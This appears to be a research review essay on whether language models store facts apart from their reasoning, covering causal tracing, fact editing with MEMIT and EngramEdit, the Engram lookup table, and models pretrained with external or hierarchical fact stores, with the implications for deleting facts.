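Some researchers look for a direction in the hidden states instead. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) subtracts the mean hidden state for memory questions from the mean for reasoning questions, and proposes that moving the state along this direction shifts the model between the two modes. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate the two kinds of question but examines whether it stays the same after further training. Such a direction could act as a switch that responds to the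 kind of question, so its existence would not mean that recall and reasoning use separate weights.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose the layers that MEMIT edits with causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method from their GPT-2 XL experiment. The natural assumption is that an edit works best where tracing locates the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact and layer, they measured the share of the lost probability that restoration recovered:

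(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised).

In one of their examples, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the noised prompt. A restoration that raised the noised probability to 0.462 would have an effect of one half.

They then edited each fact with ROME at different layers. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

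Those two percentages overstate the case a little. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the others, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of its true answer. In those experiments, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

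They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, LaW's success with certain MLP layers isn't evidence that the facts were stored there. Deletion would be easier, because an editor wouldn't need to know exactly where a fact is stored, but an edit might only hide a fact that remains elsewhere in the weights.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, give that concern more substance. They searched for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject correctly for the model to recall a fact about it. For a question about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they replaced her representation at the other layers with Bill Gates's and checked that the model still answered "German". Each model had 2,000 facts:

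| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps needed, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Average layer at which the main route ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Facts with an alternative route (%) | 80.1 | 82.7 |
| Average layer at which the alternative ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The main routes fit with recall beginning in early layers, at least for processing the subject. The alternative routes run through much deeper layers. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether models normally use these alternatives, but they might remain usable after an edit to the early layers. The experiment treats each layer as a whole, so it can't separate the role of MLPs from that of attention.

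### Shared circuits, separate answers

The best example of recall and reasoning sharing components comes from small transformers that Du and colleagues trained, which still computed the right answers where they had memorised wrong ones. On the two-step questions about people, the circuit for correct reasoning appeared to lie inside the circuit for recalling memorised answers, so disabling the shared part would damage both.

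Yet they found a way to remove only the memorised answers. The addition model had learned to add before it memorised the wrong sums, so they saved a copy from that earlier stage. They ran both versions on the same problems and replaced the later model's MLP activations with the earlier model's. Recall of the wrong answers dropped sharply, and accuracy on new problems returned to 100%.

One neuron shows how this was possible. In both versions it fired for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028, which the training data gave as 6108, its activation fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards. The neuron still contributed to addition, except on this problem, and an intervention could undo that exception while leaving the neuron in place.

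Here, recall and reasoning can be separated in behaviour even though they don't run through separate components. The technique is not yet a way to delete facts, because it needs a saved copy of the model from before it learned the unwanted answers, and it replaces activations during each run instead of changing the weights. The memorised items were also exceptions to a rule, whereas most facts, such as a person's birthplace, don't follow from a rule.

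### Which kind of separation deletion needs

| Study | Separate layers | Separate directions or weights | Separate behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning* | Weak support | Weak support | Weak support, from 60 questions |
| *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning* | Association only | Not tested | Not tested |
| Christ and colleagues | Against, for mathematics | Support, with much sharing | Support, in one direction |
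| Han, Andreas and colleagues | Mostly against | Strong support between kinds of reasoning | Strong support, but recall not tested |
| Hase and colleagues | Location is a poor guide to editing | Not tested | Edits work at many layers |
| Hochman and colleagues | Against one layer per fact | Not tested | Not tested |
| Du and colleagues | Against, in small models | Mostly shared circuits | Support, in small models |

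Erasing thousands of facts without harming reasoning requires a way to change recall while leaving reasoning unchanged. This can be possible even when the two share a layer, as the two-input memory shows, and keeping them in separate layers would not guarantee it. Changing an early layer alters the input to every later one, so a careless edit to a layer that only stores facts could still ruin the reasoning in later layers.

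MEMIT and LaW edit matrices, so they need recall and reasoning to use somewhat separate directions. Each fact can't have a direction of its own, because LaW erased about 34,600 facts from GPT-J, whose keys have 16,384 entries, and the keys for those facts can't all have been linearly independent within any one layer. The effect on reasoning therefore depends on how much reasoning uses the directions that the facts share, which none of these studies measured for a large set of facts.

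Deletion also has to prevent a model from recovering a fact by reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that models retrieve more stored facts when they reason before answering, mostly because recall itself improves and not because they break the question into steps. Recalling related facts first seems to help. LaW's test gave each model ten tokens to answer, which left almost no room for this. A model that reasons well might fail to produce a washed fact in that test but recover it after a page of thinking, and the better the wash preserved reasoning, the more likely this would be.

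## Can a model be built with its facts kept apart from its reasoning?

MEMIT and LaW are meant to remove facts from a trained model's weights, which also do other work. The alternative is to build a separate store for facts into the model before training, so that deleting a fact later means deleting its entry.

Removing the fact store from such a model directly tests whether a transformer can reason without it. If the model could still reason, that wouldn't mean that GPT-J or Llama 3 is organised the same way, because ordinary training gives a model no separate place for facts. It would be more informative if the model lost its reasoning along with a store designed for facts, because erasing facts from an ordinary model would then look much less promising.

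### A lookup table for short phrases

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) added a large table called Engram to a transformer. They did this because ordinary models spend several layers working out what a name refers to, which a table could supply in one step. In an example they take from earlier research, a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last token, its hidden state stands for the country in layers 1 to 3, the title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only in layer 6.

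At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, and a fixed formula (a hash) turns each sequence into row numbers in the table. Unrelated phrases sometimes share a row, so Engram uses eight different hashes for each length. It joins the rows into one vector, from which it computes a key k and a value v. It then compares the key with the hidden state h, which carries the wider context:

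α = σ(h·k/√d),

where h and k are first rescaled to length √d, d is the number of entries in each, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Engram adds αv to the hidden state, after a small further mixing step. Leaving aside learned scaling factors, the formula equals σ(√d·cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two vectors. With d = 2,560, a cosine of 0.1 opens the gate to 0.99 and a cosine of −0.1 closes it to below 0.01. A row that doesn't fit the context therefore has almost no effect.

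The training data doesn't label which phrases are facts. The table and the rest of the network (the backbone) learn together by predicting the next token, so the table also learns phrases that aren't facts. Its gate opens at the end of "Alexander the Great" and also at the end of "By the way". *Lngram* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a related design, where the memory's output tends to rise when a local phrase is complete.

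The separation also works in only one direction, because a table that takes in three tokens at a time can't carry out a chain of reasoning, but the backbone can still store facts.

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a model of equal size and compute. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which replace a large MLP layer with many small ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Both had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The Engram model had 55 experts per layer instead of 72, which freed 5.7 billion parameters for the table.

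| Scores in per cent | Without table | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| BBH | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |

Scores on the reasoning puzzles in BBH rose more than scores on the two tests of plain recall, which is odd if the table is a store of facts. Cheng and colleagues explain that with the table, the early layers don't have to assemble names and stock phrases, which leaves more depth for other work. In support, they found that the hidden states at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the other model. If they are right, the table helps reasoning indirectly, and removing it should weaken reasoning somewhat even if every entry is a fact or a phrase.

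### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues then suppressed the table's output in the trained model and left the backbone unchanged. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original scores on factual tests and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. After the curvature edit, OLMo-2 kept 74% to 86% of its closed-book scores and 93% to 99% of its open-book scores. The tests differ, but switching off Engram reduced recall far more than the curvature edit did, and reading moderately more.

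It did not remove all recall. The TriviaQA score fell to 29% of its original value. If the tested model was the one in the table above, the backbone alone still answered about 15% of the questions correctly, which is too many for a clean test of the separability hypothesis.

Cheng and colleagues don't report results for the reasoning tests BBH, GSM8K and MATH with the table switched off. The backbone always had the table during training, and they warn that this mismatch can add noise to tasks that mix several abilities. They therefore concentrate on factual recall and reading comprehension, which they describe as the two extremes of sensitivity to the table. That's a reasonable way to show what the table does, but reading comprehension is a poor substitute for reasoning because a model can answer many such questions by finding one statement in the passage. If recall and reading are the extremes,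 reasoning scores would fall more than reading scores, and the cause could be missing facts, missing phrases or the mismatch with training.

Adding a table doesn't guarantee that a model will store its facts there, either. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) put a similar table of 1.77 billion parameters into a 10-billion-parameter model called Logos, but the gates closed during training. Deleting the whole table changed the loss on held-out text by less than 0.001 (about 0.1% in perplexity), so whatever facts Logos knew were in the rest of the network. Unlike a standard transformer, Logos uses a mechanism other than attention in most of its layers and passes every token through the whole stack twice. Vollmer also found that the training program had not used the optimiser he had chosen. Any of these might explain why the table went unused.

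### Changing facts in the table

If a table holds a model's facts, editing the table should change those facts without changing the MLP weights. *EngramEdit* tried this on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in a table for phrases of two to four tokens. The model has no gate and averages the table's output with the token's own embedding before the first layer.

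The procedure resembles MEMIT. For each fact, the model writes four alternative wordings of the prompt. Gradient descent then finds one change to the table's output at the subject's last token that produces the new answer for all the wordings. Finally, the editor spreads these changes over the phrases involved by minimising

‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼλⱼ‖uⱼ‖².

Each row of A stands for one wording and has a 1 for every phrase in that wording. B holds the wanted changes, and the rows uⱼ of U are the changes to individual phrases. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short and common phrases because they appear more often in unrelated text. With the published settings, λ is 0.86 for the most common two-token phrases and 0.06 for a four-token phrase absent from the sample text. If a wording contained only one phrase of each kind and needed a total change of 1, the common phrase would change by 0.06 and the rare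 one by 0.89.

These are the CounterFact scores after 2,000 edits in batches of 100:

| Scores in per cent | New answer preferred | Same, for paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| *EngramEdit* | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| Fine-tuning the table at the subject | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| MoEEdit, on MLP weights | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning MLP weights | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |

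MoEEdit is a method for mixture-of-experts models that is related to AlphaEdit. The experiment did not include MEMIT. It also left out AlphaEdit, because the original version edits a single MLP matrix rather than a set of experts.

Simple fine-tuning of the table was as good as the full method at leaving similar subjects unchanged, so the benefit seems to come mostly from where the edit is made. This is because the editor stores each change under an exact phrase, and the change has no effect on text without that phrase. An edit to an MLP matrix can affect every token that passes through it.

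This makes it less surprising that the model kept over 96% of its average score on general tasks through 5,000 sequential edits, whereas sequential MEMIT edits had destroyed smaller models after far fewer. Most test questions probably contained few edited phrases. The largest drop was on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The evaluation used the same six tasks as AlphaEdit's, with 100 questions each, so it could have missed a loss of multi-step reasoning.

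A separate test, MQuAKE, did require the model to combine changed facts. When it wrote out its reasoning, the model correctly answered 36.9% of two-step questions and 15.1% of four-step ones. The best competing methods reached 12.6% and 9.7%. Evidently, the backbone can at least sometimes reason with a fact rewritten in the table.

The edits sit on top of the original table entries and don't delete them. When the experimenters switched off the changes belonging to a fact (4.7 on average), the model stopped preferring the new answer on 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts where it had preferred it. The old fact might also be in the backbone, with the table edit overriding it, a possibility that Hase and colleagues raised for MLP edits.

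### Training a model to look facts up

A stricter design keeps facts out of the weights from the start. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained small models to query a database of 54.6 million triplets taken from Wikipedia. In the training text, a sentence about Napoleon's birth contains a lookup for his birth date, then the date that the database returns, and then the rest of the sentence. The training loss skips the returned values:

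L = −Σₜ∉M log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where M is the set of positions those values occupy. The model gets no reward for predicting the date from memory, only for making the lookup and using the result.

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replaced the triplets with free pieces of text and the written query with the model's hidden state. Both groups compared their models with ordinary ones of the same size and training text, and then switched the store off:

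| Scores in per cent | Ordinary model | With store | Store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 382 million parameters | | | |
| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Accuracy of written biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360 million parameters | | | |
| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
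| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |

Without the store, these models usually score lower than ordinary ones on tests of factual knowledge, but they still get some answers right. On PopQA, the gap between the two is under two points. Some of the remaining score may come from guessing. In one T-REx item, for example, the missing word in "Jaideep Sahni is an Indian ___" is "actor". Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights.

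Language understanding hardly changed. On five multiple-choice tests, Zhao's 382-million-parameter model averaged 37.8% and its ordinary counterpart 37.7%, but guessing would average 30.7%, so the scores had little room to fall. Feldman and colleagues provide a better comparison, 55.1% against 55.0%, from models trained on more text. Their tests include HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, two of the three tests in LaW's average. The model with a store scored 46.9% on HellaSwag and the ordinary one 47.3%. On ARC-Easy they scored 66.1% and 68.4%, a small loss that could come from science facts the model never memorised.

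So a small model can learn language and some common sense about equally well while memorising fewer facts. It is unknown whether the same is true of reasoning, because none of the five tests requires multi-step reasoning. Neither paper reports separate scores on these tests with the store on and off. Zhao and colleagues call complex reasoning an open challenge for their approach, and say that benchmarks for separating it from knowledge have not been explored enough.

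Deletion is easy in these models. Both groups used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, and removed the database entries for 5% of the authors. By TOFU's statistical test, the resulting models were indistinguishable from models that had never trained on those authors, and their other scores did not fall. Deleting entries doesn't change the weights, so it can't damage them, but it also can't remove a fact that has leaked into them.

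### Memory banks sorted by topic

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, kept the store of facts inside the network, as extra MLP neurons. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 topics, then repeatedly split each topic into 16, reaching 65,536 topics at the fourth level. A topic can have its own block of neurons, which is loaded and trained only on text that matches the topic. Training on unrelated documents then interferes less with rare facts.

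A 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the right atomic number for 17% of the elements that its training text mentioned least. With about 10% more parameters loaded from the bank, it gave the right number for 83%. The bank also raised a 160-million-parameter model's score on a group of knowledge tests from 34.1% to 40.3%, close to the 40.9% of an ordinary model more than twice its size. That group includes HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, which Wang and colleagues had counted as reasoning tests for LaW.

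In some of the experiments, Pouransari and colleagues trained an ordinary model first, froze it and then trained only the bank of memory blocks. Removing the bank restores the original model exactly, so doing so can't harm its reasoning. But this works because the facts in the bank were added last, and the original model keeps all the facts it already had. Deleting a block would also remove much of what the bank holds on a topic rather than one chosen fact. The group left improving the main model's reasoning to future work.

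### From designed models to ordinary ones

These designs differ from ordinary training in ways that probably matter for erasing facts. Zhao and Feldman removed the reward for memorising marked facts. Pouransari limited which texts could change which neurons. In GPT-J, every training text could change every MLP matrix, and nothing in training penalised storing a fact in the same directions that a reasoning step used. Even if a store-trained model reasoned perfectly without its store, an editor might still find no separation between facts and reasoning in GPT-J.

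Testing the more basic question of whether a transformer can reason without its fact store requires a model that reasons well to begin with. Cheng and colleagues' model with Engram solves 60.6% of GSM8K, so even a loss of four or five points would be noticeable. An experimenter could switch off the Engram table, train the backbone briefly on invented stories to reduce the resulting mismatch, and then ask multi-step questions with every fact in the prompt. Repeating the training and questions with the model built without a table would show how much of any change came from the extra training.
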